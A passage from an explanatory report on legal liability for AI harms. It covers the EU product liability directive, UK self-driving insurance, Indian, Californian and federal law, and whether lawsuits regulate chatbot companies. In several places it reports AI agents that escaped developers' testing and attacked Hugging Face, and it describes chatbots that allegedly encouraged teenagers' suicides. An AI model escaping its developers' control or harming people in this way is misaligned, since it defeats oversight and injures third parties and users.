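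Only human beings can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. OpenAI would also have had a defence if the agents that attacked Hugging Face were never placed on the market or put into service.

A chatbot's bad advice may not count as a defect, because the preamble distinguishes software from information, which is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the old law to an Austrian newspaper that had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader injured herself, and the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company will compare its product to that newspaper. The patient's best reply is that the newspaper only carried a columnist's advice, while the assistant's software produced the advice, as it was meant to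 do. That seems the better view, but the first European cases will probably have to decide how to separate software from information, much as Judge Conway had to separate design from expression in *Garcia*.

### Evidence and presumptions

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Before that, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can get a court order requiring the company to hand over relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. Judges can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. This disclosure rule brings continental Europe closer to American discovery, though the claimant needs some evidence first.

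The directive also tells courts to presume a defect in several situations, which the company can then try to rebut:

- The company fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- The claimant faces excessive difficulties, especially technical ones, in proving the defect, and shows that a defect is likely.

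Once the claimant has proved a defect, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect. If technical difficulty makes the link hard to prove, the claimant may only have to show that it is likely. These rules would help the Raines with questions about how OpenAI trained and tested its model. They would help less with OpenAI's argument that Adam was already at grave risk before he used ChatGPT, because that difficulty concerns Adam's life rather than the technology.

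Companies have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence fits the known problems of AI poorly, even though nobody fully understands how a large model produces its answers. Developers have published warnings for years that their models invent facts. States may abolish the defence, and Finland's draft omits it.

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) also reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use softer wording than "excessive difficulties", which might let more claimants benefit from the presumption. States are not supposed to make the rules stricter or looser except where the directive allows it, so courts may have to decide whether the softer wording is valid. Inside Privacy reports that the Dutch draft did not expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm. That could matter to someone who became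 dependent on a chatbot but was never diagnosed.

### Four countries ready, and others late

At least four of the 27 member states have passed the laws they need. In late summer Reed Smith counted three (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), with twelve more at the draft stage, seven taking first steps and five with no known progress. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament followed on 8 October and that the law was published on 27 October. The true number may be higher, since the Netherlands and Slovakia were also close. Sweden's parliament planned to vote on 25 November on a law that would start on 1 January 2027, about three weeks late, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Austria had only a ministry draft five days before the deadline. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland, which follows some EU product rules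 after Brexit, has the same deadline.

A country's delay in implementing an EU directive can change the defendant. A directive binds states, so a person in a country that missed the deadline cannot sue a private company on the directive alone. Judges there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. If that isn't enough, the injured person may be able to sue the state, because the Court of Justice held in *Francovich* (1991) that a government can owe compensation to people harmed by its failure to implement a directive.

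As first published, the new rules applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules to products placed there before that date. Neither covered products launched on that day, so in May the EU moved the start of the new rules a day earlier.

The old rules still govern older products, a distinction that is hard to apply to software that changes constantly. ChatGPT has been available in Europe since 2022. Under the new directive, claims normally expire ten years after a product's launch, but a substantial modification restarts that period. Claimants may therefore argue that a new model also makes ChatGPT a new product when deciding which rules apply. OpenAI would have reason to call it the same product with an upgrade.

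### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for people whose claims depend on fault. It would have covered harms that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination or financial loss, wherever national law already allowed compensation for them. It would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and made causation easier to prove.

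Suppose an employer ignores a legal duty to have a person supervise its hiring software. Under the proposal, a rejected applicant would have had to prove that breach, show that it probably affected the software's ranking, and show that the ranking caused the rejection. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the ranking, unless the employer proved otherwise. National duties of care, not the proposal, would have determined whether the applicant should sue the employer or the vendor.

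The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Fault claims over AI therefore rest on 27 sets of national rules, with no common rules to help claimants with evidence. The Munich publisher that got an order against Google did not need such help, because it did not have to prove fault. A European company seeking damages for lost contracts, as Wolf River is in Minnesota, would need it.

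Members of the European Parliament disagree over whether to bring back the withdrawn law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while Arba Kokalari of the centre right argued that the EU's AI Act is already a full rulebook. Kokalari's argument is weak on compensation because the AI Act itself gives an injured person no claim for damages. It does let authorities fine companies, and breaking its safety rules can trigger the product directive's presumption of a defect. The EU has also delayed a core part of the act.

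Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers testing and development because of the incidents with escaped agents. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) focuses its discussion of the withdrawn law on responsibility for harm that AI agents cause before they are sold, which the product directive barely covers. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

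### Britain's insurer, India's supply chain

Britain has gone furthest in naming one defendant, though only for cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the injured person. The victim does not have to show that the software was defective or anyone was careless. The insurer can claim the money back from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. If the owner skipped a safety-critical update, the insurer still pays an injured pedestrian but may recover the money from the owner.

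The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers to the government for how the vehicle drives. The regulator can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. The person in the driving seat has immunity from most driving offences while the vehicle drives itself. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

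These rules leave the insurer to argue over whether software is a product. Britain's product liability statute dates from 1987 and defines a product as goods or electricity, so an insurer trying to recover from a carmaker's software supplier may face the same product-or-service dispute as the American families. The rules' main achievement is that the victim no longer has to wait for that dispute to be settled, but they depend on compulsory insurance, which doesn't exist for chatbots.

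It also wouldn't have covered the Key Largo crash, since Autopilot only assisted the driver. But British drivers must carry unlimited insurance for injuring other people, so in Britain the victims could have recovered from McGee's insurer. Tesla became the necessary defendant more because Florida has no such requirement than because of any uncertainty about AI.

India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 instead spreads responsibility along the supply chain. A consumer can claim against the manufacturer, the seller or the service provider, on different grounds for each. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tries to fit AI companies into these roles. It classes model developers and data providers as manufacturers, and businesses that only use a tuned model as service providers. A company that adapts a model for a new purpose could be a seller, and also a service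 provider if it offers the service itself.

The seller label fits that last company poorly. An application company that retrains a model may have created the defect, and it could count as a manufacturer under the EU directive. The Indian definition of a product also refers to things in a "gaseous, liquid, or solid state", a phrase that fits a language model awkwardly. Claimants may do better by arguing that the service was deficient.

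The act covers injury, property damage and the distress that accompanies them, but excludes commercial and economic loss from product liability. It also excludes services supplied free of charge, so a person harmed by the free version of a chatbot may have no claim where a paying subscriber does. The EU directive covers free products if a business supplies them commercially. Kumar and colleagues had seen no AI-related consumer cases in Indian courts by August 2026, which they attribute partly to low awareness and a lack of technical capacity, so the act's wide reach remains untested. The act also has no mechanism for dividing liability among several AI companies.

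### California and Colorado

California's AB 316 removes a defence but doesn't create a claim. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada tried a version of that argument in *Moffatt* and lost, even though no such statute applied. AB 316 may matter more for agents. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence under California law, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that its agents acted on their own. It could still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the attack, or that somebody else was partly to blame. K&L Gates sees the law as keeping disputes about cause tied to the facts. AB 316 wouldn't establish the intent that the federal hacking statute requires.

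SB 243 does create a claim against the application company. It governs companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. The operator must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows the user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured because the operator broke these rules can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

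The fixed sum could become large if judges count each missed reminder as a separate violation. In a hypothetical case, a 14-year-old who chatted for seven hours a day would miss two reminders daily, adding up to 200 violations and $200,000 over 100 days. A similar dispute arose in Illinois over fingerprint scans before the legislature intervened.

Character.AI clearly fits the definition, and families will argue that ChatGPT does too because it has memory and a human-like manner. The clinic's assistant probably doesn't, because the statute excludes bots used only for customer service or a business's own operations. A developer that only supplies a model is not an operator, so a family suing one still needs a component claim. The statute does not replace claims under other laws, and K&L Gates expects claimants to cite it in negligence and product cases to show that the danger was foreseeable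 and that safeguards were reasonable.

Colorado passed a broader statute in 2024 that required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Only the attorney general could enforce it. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law before it took effect. For a rejected job applicant, the useful part of the new law is its rule dividing fault between the developer and the deployer in certain discrimination cases, but the applicant still needs a claim under existing discrimination law. If each company pays only its own share, the applicant would have the same reason as a Florida accident victim to sue both.

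### Bills in Congress

Federal law has no general rule on who pays for AI harm. The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would subject AI developers to product liability claims such as design defect and failure to warn. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) explains that the bill also covers deployers who misuse an AI system and harm someone, and that individuals, groups of claimants and attorneys general could all sue in federal court. The bill would largely settle whether an AI system is a product. The firm compares it to Ashley St. Clair's suit over Grok's images, in which she sued the tool's maker but none of the users who requested them.

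The bill has not become law and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Its sponsor, Dick Durbin of Illinois, leaves the Senate at the same time.

The escaped agents have increased support for the idea. In autumn 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that others misuse or that carry out attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. One result is the SAFE AI Act, which is only a discussion draft with a single Republican backer. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and would not override stronger state laws. Hugging Face is the obvious example of a third party. A teenager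 harmed by his own conversations probably isn't one, so the families in the coordinated California cases would gain little from the act.

### Old statutes and new ones

Lawyers choose defendants under statutes too. Most of the claims over data, hiring and advertising were already statutory. Derek Mobley sued Workday under federal employment statutes, the Eightfold claimants rely on a 1970 act, and Amazon used the hacking statute against Perplexity. Each of those laws names a responsible party, but Congress chose the words "agent", "consumer reporting agency" and "accesses" before anyone had to apply them to AI, so judges decide which company they describe.

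Newer wording reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. California's rule on AI that poses as a doctor came into force after Winters collapsed, so his lawyers may not be able to use it. European courts will have to decide when retraining a model is a substantial modification, and when a company that releases a free model is acting commercially. A lawyer can influence those decisions by choosing which facts to stress, as in *Mobley*.

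The new laws also don't usually stop a claimant from suing someone else. The EU directive leaves contract, negligence and data protection claims in place, so the patient could sue the start-up under the directive and the clinic for negligence. She would still bring both claims, because the clinic's insurance may be worth more than the start-up. The British car rule changes a lawyer's choice of defendant more than the other laws do, because the victim of a self-driving car can go straight to one insurer without first finding out what went wrong.

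## Judging whether lawsuits work as regulation

Most people harmed by AI cannot rely on a statute as clear as Britain's car law, so court rulings and settlements are the closest thing they have to rules for how companies should behave. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) raised the possibility that American judges will set de facto standards for AI safety before Congress passes any.

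Lawsuits work as regulation if they meet four tests that a good statute meets. They must change the conduct of companies that nobody has sued, and they must set public rules so that those companies can find out what is required. The rules must cover the main harms, including ones that no lawyer could profit from pursuing, and must arrive while the products that caused the harm are still in use. Real statutes often fall short too (Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination never took effect), so lawsuits can be worth having without passing every test perfectly.

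### Changes after the chatbot suits

OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT a week after Adam Raine's parents sued it on 26 August 2025, and launched them at the end of September. A parent can link an account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and get an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry and a Senate hearing on chatbots both came after the announcement, so they can't explain it. But OpenAI said it had already been working on such features. Newspapers also reported Adam's death on the day his parents sued, so outsiders can't tell whether the lawsuit or the bad publicity mattered more.

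Character Technologies took longer. It announced new safety features on the day Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, and a separate model for teenagers days after more parents sued that December. But it let minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters until November 2025. By then it faced five suits, and Judge Conway had refused to dismiss most of the first. The company attributed the change to news reports and questions from regulators, but a company defending a wrongful death suit has good reason not to credit the suit, so its explanation is weak evidence of its motives. Legislators may also have influenced the decision. California's governor had signed the companion chatbot law about two weeks before the company announced the change, and US senators had introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors the day before the announcement. The change went further than the California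 law required.

Meta is a useful comparison because it changed its chatbots without facing a suit of this kind. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta deleted the passages and said within weeks that it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025), which the law professor Edward Lee updated that November, lists 13 product liability suits, all against OpenAI or against Character Technologies and Google. Meta's lawyers knew what such a suit could cost, since the company was already defending thousands of suits over social media, but the first push for the changes came from a news report.

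Attorneys general have also pressured companies that nobody had sued over a chatbot injury. In December 2025, 42 of them sent a letter asking each recipient to confirm that it would adopt a long list of safeguards. ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists 13 addressees, although two of them, Luka and Replika, are the same business. Only OpenAI, Google and Character Technologies were on Lee's list of product liability defendants a month earlier. The letter had no legal force, but it reached companies such as Apple and Anthropic at almost no cost.

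A change a company makes after one suit can become the target of the next. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI reads only "Not so", with a footnote to OpenAI's web page on parental controls. Such suits should make companies describe their safeguards more accurately, unless they decide to say less about them.

Illinois provides better evidence that the threat of litigation can change what companies do. Sony decided not to sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognises faces, in Illinois because of the state's biometric privacy act. But the rule came from a statute that sets fixed damages for each violation, and Sony avoided the state instead of asking customers for consent.

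Even a widely known penalty may not stop the conduct it punishes. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented, and newspapers around the world reported it. Press Council's *Beyond regulation* describes a dataset of 500 AI cases, in which cases about the legal profession rose from 3 in 2021 to 32 in 2024. Far more lawyers were using AI by 2024, so the penalty may have prevented some cases, but it did not stop the practice.

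### Settlements as rules

A settlement binds only the parties to it. Detroit's agreement on face recognition, SafeRent's on tenants with vouchers and Clearview's with the ACLU are public, and each sets out in detail what the defendant must do. Other police forces, screening companies and face-search vendors can copy the terms to be safe, but the terms don't show them what the law requires, because no judge has decided that the defendants broke it.

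Many settlements are confidential. The one Character Technologies and Google reached in Garcia's case also covered four other cases, from Texas, Colorado and New York, and nobody outside knows whether the companies promised to change anything. The Texas case was already in arbitration, where an arbitrator made a partial award in September 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Chatbot companies can therefore learn little from the first five suits over chatbot injuries beyond Conway's preliminary order. Settlements with attorneys general, such as the one Meta reached with the states in August 2026, usually take the form of a public court order that a judge can enforce. That makes them closer to regulation, but each order still names only one company.

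A large settlement can influence other companies without setting a legal rule. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for having downloaded pirated copies. The terms are public, so any developer can estimate the cost of doing the same. But the judge had found fault only with the piracy and had held that training on books was fair use, so the settlement is no guide for authors who object to the training itself. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parallel litigation in 100-plus copyright suits v. AI companies produces litigation quagmire* (2026) still counted ten suits against Anthropic in June, including several by music companies and book publishers that the settlement did not cover.

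Published opinions are a better source of rules, but many don't address what a company should have done. Yu and Hutson found that judges often dispose of AI cases on jurisdiction, standing or arbitration. In *Force v. Facebook*, one of their examples, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred claims over the recommendation of content linked to terrorist attacks, without deciding whether the algorithm had caused harm. A company can learn from that opinion that it can't be sued on those facts, but not how to design the algorithm.

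How much a company can rely on a court opinion also depends on the subject. Chelle and Ahmad found that American courts apply traditional doctrines to AI fairly consistently in discrimination and copyright cases, and less consistently in cases about speech, privacy and authorship. Chatbot companies face much of their litigation in these less settled areas.

### Which harms reach a court

Yu and Hutson's study provides the most systematic evidence on coverage. They searched GovInfo, the US government's public archive, for federal court opinions that used the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", with a final search on 25 April 2026. They kept the 727 opinions in which the search term appeared within the first ten pages. One researcher read these and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559 opinions from 2006 to 2026.

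In hand checks, GPT-5's coding scored 0.86 for topic and 0.84 for the parties' roles, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the search would miss opinions that used "algorithm" or "automated decision system" instead of the search terms, as older cases about hiring and public benefits often do.

The largest group, 217 opinions, concerns AI used in the court process, typically by a litigant who filed AI-written documents. The other opinions cover intellectual property (135), consumer protection (86), data protection (43), harmful conduct such as negligence or causing distress (38), discrimination (22) and competition (18). Cases about the legal profession were also the largest group in the dataset the Press Council describes, at 92 of 500. Courts regulate this use of AI most directly, because a judge can fine a lawyer or ban a practice without waiting for an injured person to sue.

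Yu and Hutson compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public record of reported AI failures, as it stood in March 2026. Discrimination accounts for 147 incidents, 14.88 per cent of the total, and 22 opinions. Those 22 are 4.69 per cent of the 469 opinions counted in the study's table, 3.9 per cent of the 559 counted in its text, and 6.4 per cent of the 342 that are not about AI in court. On any of these totals, discrimination's share of opinions is less than half its share of incidents.

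The gap is wider for harms that no existing claim describes. Failures and limitations of AI systems make up 26 per cent of the recorded incidents, and disinformation and surveillance at scale make up 8.5 per cent, but neither category has a match among the opinions. The study attributes part of this to the rule that a negligence claim needs an injury, so nobody has a case after a near miss. Intellectual property shows the opposite mismatch, with 135 opinions but only 2 incidents in the closest category.

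These comparisons are rough. The database relies heavily on press reports, covers many countries, and was not designed to record copyright disputes. Only one researcher matched its categories to the legal ones, and a single incident can produce several opinions or none. Yu and Hutson suggest that discrimination cases are rare partly because claimants often have to prove intent. That explains constitutional cases well but not hiring cases, where applicants can bring disparate impact claims, which don't require proof of intent. The likelier obstacle in hiring is that applicants never learn about the software.

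Counting lawsuits instead of opinions gives a more current picture. George Washington University's law school runs *DAIL*, a database that follows AI cases from the first complaint, even if no judge writes an opinion. Its founder, Robert Brauneis, said in GW Today's *A Database from GW Law Informs Users on Litigation Relating to AI* (2023) that anyone who waits for a published decision "might be a year or two behind". *SueTheMap*, an interactive map built on the database, showed 293 cases in early 2026. The consultancy J.S. Held (2026) was tracking 426 in July, and AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* counted 168 in the federal trial courts by early 2026, 94 of them filed in 2025.

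| Source | What it counts | Latest total |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and Hutson | Federal opinions in which AI is central | 559, April 2026 |
| J.S. Held | AI lawsuits in all industries | 426, July 2026 |
| *SueTheMap*, from the George Washington data | AI cases from the complaint onwards, except patent cases | 293, early 2026 |
| AI Law Wiki | AI cases in federal trial courts | 168, early 2026 |
| ChatGPT Is Eating the World | US copyright suits against AI companies | 118, June 2026 |
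| ChatGPT Is Eating the World | US product liability suits against AI companies | 13, November 2025 |
| ChatGPT Is Eating the World | US defamation suits against AI companies | 6, November 2025 |

The totals in the last two rows are badly out of date. The Guardian (2026) reported 30 new suits against OpenAI on a single day in September, all for victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. That is more than twice the product liability total of ten months earlier. The number of suits is also a poor measure of coverage, because 30 people harmed in one attack count as 30 cases, while a class action for thousands of people counts as one.

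### Who sues whom

Yu and Hutson also recorded how the two sides in each opinion were related. They call a party an "owner" if it develops, licenses or owns the AI, and a "user" if it applies the AI in its own work, so a user is roughly a deployer. The table shows the opinions in which people affected by an AI system sued an owner or a user.

| Type of claim | Suits against the owner | Suits against the deployer | Owner's share |
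|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 26 | 14 | 65% |
| Harmful conduct | 15 | 12 | 56% |
| Consumer protection | 46 | 48 | 49% |
| Discrimination | 7 | 14 | 33% |

This is the pattern we would expect if the choice of claim steered plaintiffs toward particular defendants. Discrimination and data protection claims lead to opposite kinds of defendant, and consumer protection claims, which can be brought against any trader, divide almost evenly between the two.

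However, the numbers are too small to prove much. According to a standard statistical test, differences this large would appear about one time in ten even if the type of claim made no difference. The test probably overstates the evidence, since one lawsuit can produce several opinions. The consumer protection figures add up to 94, but the study has only 86 opinions on the subject, so some must be counted more than once.

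A larger problem is that the opinions concern different events. An employer that rejects applicants and a company that copies photographs have done different things, so they would face different claims even if lawyers gave no thought to steering. A proper test would compare the defendants under each claim for a single incident. The face recognition suits in Illinois, Cardiff and Detroit come close, but they are few, and the claimants had different complaints. Yu and Hutson also assigned each party only one role. A company such as OpenAI, which builds a chatbot and runs it for the public, counts as an owner whatever the claim, so they couldn't detect steering in suits against it.

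### Choosing a rich defendant first

The same pattern could arise if the choice of defendant determined the claim. A lawyer who works for a share of the winnings might pick a defendant that can pay and then look for a claim to bring against it.

OpenAI was a defendant in 71 of the 168 federal cases that AI Law Wiki counted. Edelson (2026), the law firm representing the Tumbler Ridge families, lists five kinds of claim, ranging from negligence to unfair competition, in the seven suits it filed in April. Every suit names OpenAI and Sam Altman, so changing the claim would not have changed the defendants.

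All five Character.AI suits on ChatGPT Is Eating the World's list named Google, and all five included an aiding and abetting claim against Google alone. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes Google as a company that had invested heavily in the start-up. The families did not need that claim to sue Character.AI, which ran the chatbot. It looks like their lawyers added it to reach the defendant with money. By contrast, a father who sued Google in March 2026 over his son's conversations with Gemini, Google's own chatbot, needed only claims of design defect, failure to warn and negligence, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

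Other facts count against the idea that plaintiffs choose defendants for their money. OpenAI runs the most popular chatbot and trained it on a lot of copyrighted work, so it would attract many suits even if it were poor. People sued Clearview repeatedly although it couldn't afford a large cash settlement. Kentucky sued Character.AI but not Google, which was by far the richest company involved but did not fit a deception claim. Nvidia sells the chips that most AI models run on and is one of the richest companies in the world. Authors have sued it over language models it trained itself, but no family on Lee's November 2025 list had sued it for supplying the hardware behind a chatbot.

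The most likely explanation combines the two. Lawyers look for a defendant that can pay, and the elements of the available claims limit which rich companies they can bring into a case and keep there. Google stayed in *Garcia* because Conway accepted that it might have supplied a component. Its wealth alone would not have kept it in the case. A defendant's wealth probably matters less in suits by organisations such as the ACLU, whose lawyers don't depend on a share of the damages.

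### Slow courts and fast products

Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, and the court scheduled her trial for November 2026. A two-year wait is normal in American courts, but a company can replace a chatbot's model in that time. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, five months before Scott Winters's lawyers asked a court to order the model's destruction.

Copyright cases have moved even more slowly. Of the 118 suits Lee was tracking in June 2026, few had produced a ruling on whether training on copyrighted work is lawful, and Lee thought it might be several years before the Supreme Court decided the question. OpenAI faced 24 of the suits and was the only AI company with most of its cases before one judge. Meta faced 14 and Anthropic 10, before various judges who may disagree.

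Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, argues that delay also changes the result. A judge who might have ruled against an AI company in 2023 would now be ruling against an industry that businesses across the country depend on. His example is the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which began in 2023. In the first months of 2026, the court's record of the case grew from entry 1,082 to entry 1,266, a letter about an expert's deposition, while Anthropic's annualised revenue doubled to nearly $20 billion in roughly the same period. Few judges would want to outlaw a whole industry's methods if the law allowed another reading. In his view, the delay has "loaded the dice" in favour of AI companies on copyright.

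The argument is convincing for copyright, because a ruling against training would threaten every developer at once, but it is weaker for the chatbot deaths. A jury could award the Raines many millions of dollars without endangering the industry, so a judge has less reason to hesitate in 2027 than Wilf-Townsend's copyright judge does. The delay still hurts the families and leaves other companies unsure whether a chatbot is a product. Wilf-Townsend accepts that delay can also work against AI. A hospital that can't tell who would pay for an AI system's mistake may decide not to use the system, even if it would help patients.

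Courts can act quickly when an order covers only one account or one statement. A San Francisco judge kept an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account locked within weeks of the victim's suit, and a Hamburg court banned a false statement by Grok the month after it appeared. An order to change how a company designs its chatbot takes longer because it requires evidence that takes years to collect.

Legislation can move faster than its reputation suggests. A California senator introduced the companion chatbot bill in January 2025, and it took effect a year later, before any jury had heard a chatbot death case. Garcia campaigned for the bill, and her lawsuit may have affected other companies more through that law than through Conway's ruling. Axios likewise expected the growing number of suits to put pressure on Congress.

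Wilf-Townsend recommends that legislators stop relying on private lawsuits to establish basic rules and instead use rules written and enforced by agencies, clear lines for when a company is liable or safe from liability, and checks by independent auditors. He also wants judges to do less fact-gathering before they answer questions of law, but this could exclude important evidence. In *Walters*, the evidence about what the journalist knew and how OpenAI warned its users was important to the result, and it would not have been available on a motion to dismiss.

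### Is negligence the right tool?

The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan gives courts a larger role in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that negligence should be the main legal basis for suits over general-purpose AI models. Most scholars have preferred strict liability for defective products or abnormally dangerous activities, or have wanted companies to answer for an AI system as they do for an employee.

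His first reason is that negligence covers more cases. Product liability generally applies to something a company has sold or distributed, so it is hard to apply to a model that escapes from the developer's own tests, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face, or to one that is stolen or given away. Negligence covers all of these because it depends only on whether the company took reasonable care. His second reason is that powerful models bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer. A developer that has to pay for every harm, however careful it was, may withhold useful abilities. A court hearing a negligence case can weigh those benefits when it decides what was reasonable.

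Negligence also has two weaknesses that Ramakrishnan thinks judges could repair. One is what he calls the "remedial black-hole problem". The law usually imposes no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional distress. If a careless developer's AI sales agent cheats a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim, and the agent can't be sued for fraud. Ramakrishnan would have judges borrow from criminal law and the law of intentional wrongs, so that developers have a duty to take care not to release an agent that does things that would be unlawful if a person did them.

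The other weakness is that fault is hard to prove. If a chatbot encouraged a family's son to kill himself, the family may need expensive experts to show exactly what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan notes that many of the best experts used to work at the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to models, so claimants may struggle to find one willing to testify. He proposes that when a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, the behaviour alone should be enough to get the case to a jury. Courts already apply a similar rule to accidents that don't normally happen without carelessness.

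In the invented clinic case, the patient's lawyer expected a fee of $133,000 and costs of $300,000, including $240,000 to prove that the design was defective. If a negligence claim against the start-up had the same chances without needing that evidence, the lawyer would expect to gain $73,000 instead of losing $167,000. The real saving would be smaller, because the start-up would call its own experts and the patient would have to answer them. But a rule allowing such a claim would still make lawyers more willing to sue the company behind the chatbot as well as the clinic.

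Ramakrishnan doesn't think negligence law is enough, even with these changes. A company that investigates its models' dangers creates evidence for the people who sue it, so the threat of liability discourages it from looking. This applies to any industry, but he considers it worse in AI, where developers hold most of the knowledge about the risks. Liability also can't deter a harm so large that paying for it would bankrupt the company. A developer that expects one disaster to ruin it might even take bigger risks, hoping to earn enough to survive.

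In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature. He now writes that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging, and that the law should require developers to investigate and reduce risks while independent parties check their work. In the meantime, legislatures could improve liability law, for example by imposing extra damages on a company that failed to look for or disclose the harm it caused, or that never hired independent investigators.

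### The case against rule by litigation

*America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues against letting courts set the rules for AI. It says litigation is slow, expensive and secretive, and leads companies to design products to satisfy lawyers. When several companies contribute to one AI system, none can know in advance how a court would divide the blame. This uncertainty favours the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and settlements that would put a start-up out of business.

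R Street's estimate that 70 to 80 per cent of American tort costs go to lawyers and administration looks too high. An institute of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which also campaigns against lawsuits, has estimated that claimants receive about 53 cents of each dollar, which would put the share at under half. Even at that share, lawsuits are a very expensive way to compensate people, though this is a stronger argument against small claims than against large ones.

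R Street also complains that arbitration clauses, standing rules and the difficulty of bringing class actions keep many AI claims out of court, and warns that a flood of lawsuits will overwhelm developers. Both can be true if the rules block good claims over small losses while weak claims over large sums produce settlements. But the two problems need different reforms, since making class actions easier would help people who are shut out of court but also increase the number of lawsuits developers face.

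R Street's preferred alternative is closer to the current cases than its paper's title suggests. It accepts liability for defective systems that cause tangible injuries, and it would keep using general consumer protection, civil rights and contract law against AI companies. Those laws support the claims against Workday, OpenAI and UnitedHealth. R Street mainly opposes measures that create new liability under vague standards, such as the AI LEAD Act. It would rather have industry groups write safety standards, companies that follow them receive certification, and courts enforce them in individual disputes.

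That plan's weakness is that companies would write their own standards. R Street relies on informed customers to punish careless companies, but Suzanne Adams was not a customer of OpenAI, and a job applicant doesn't choose the employer's software. Wilf-Townsend and Ramakrishnan also want clear rules before harm occurs, but they would give more of the work to agencies and independent checkers.

One of Ramakrishnan's proposals is for legislatures to impose extra penalties on a developer that causes a catastrophe after failing to adopt a precaution that a comparable developer already used. The penalties would apply only if the precaution would probably have prevented the harm. Once one company introduced a safeguard, its competitors would have a reason to adopt it before anyone sued them. The plan depends on some developer adopting a safeguard first, and a developer might hold back a costly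 one if its competitors' adoption of it would later make it hard to drop.
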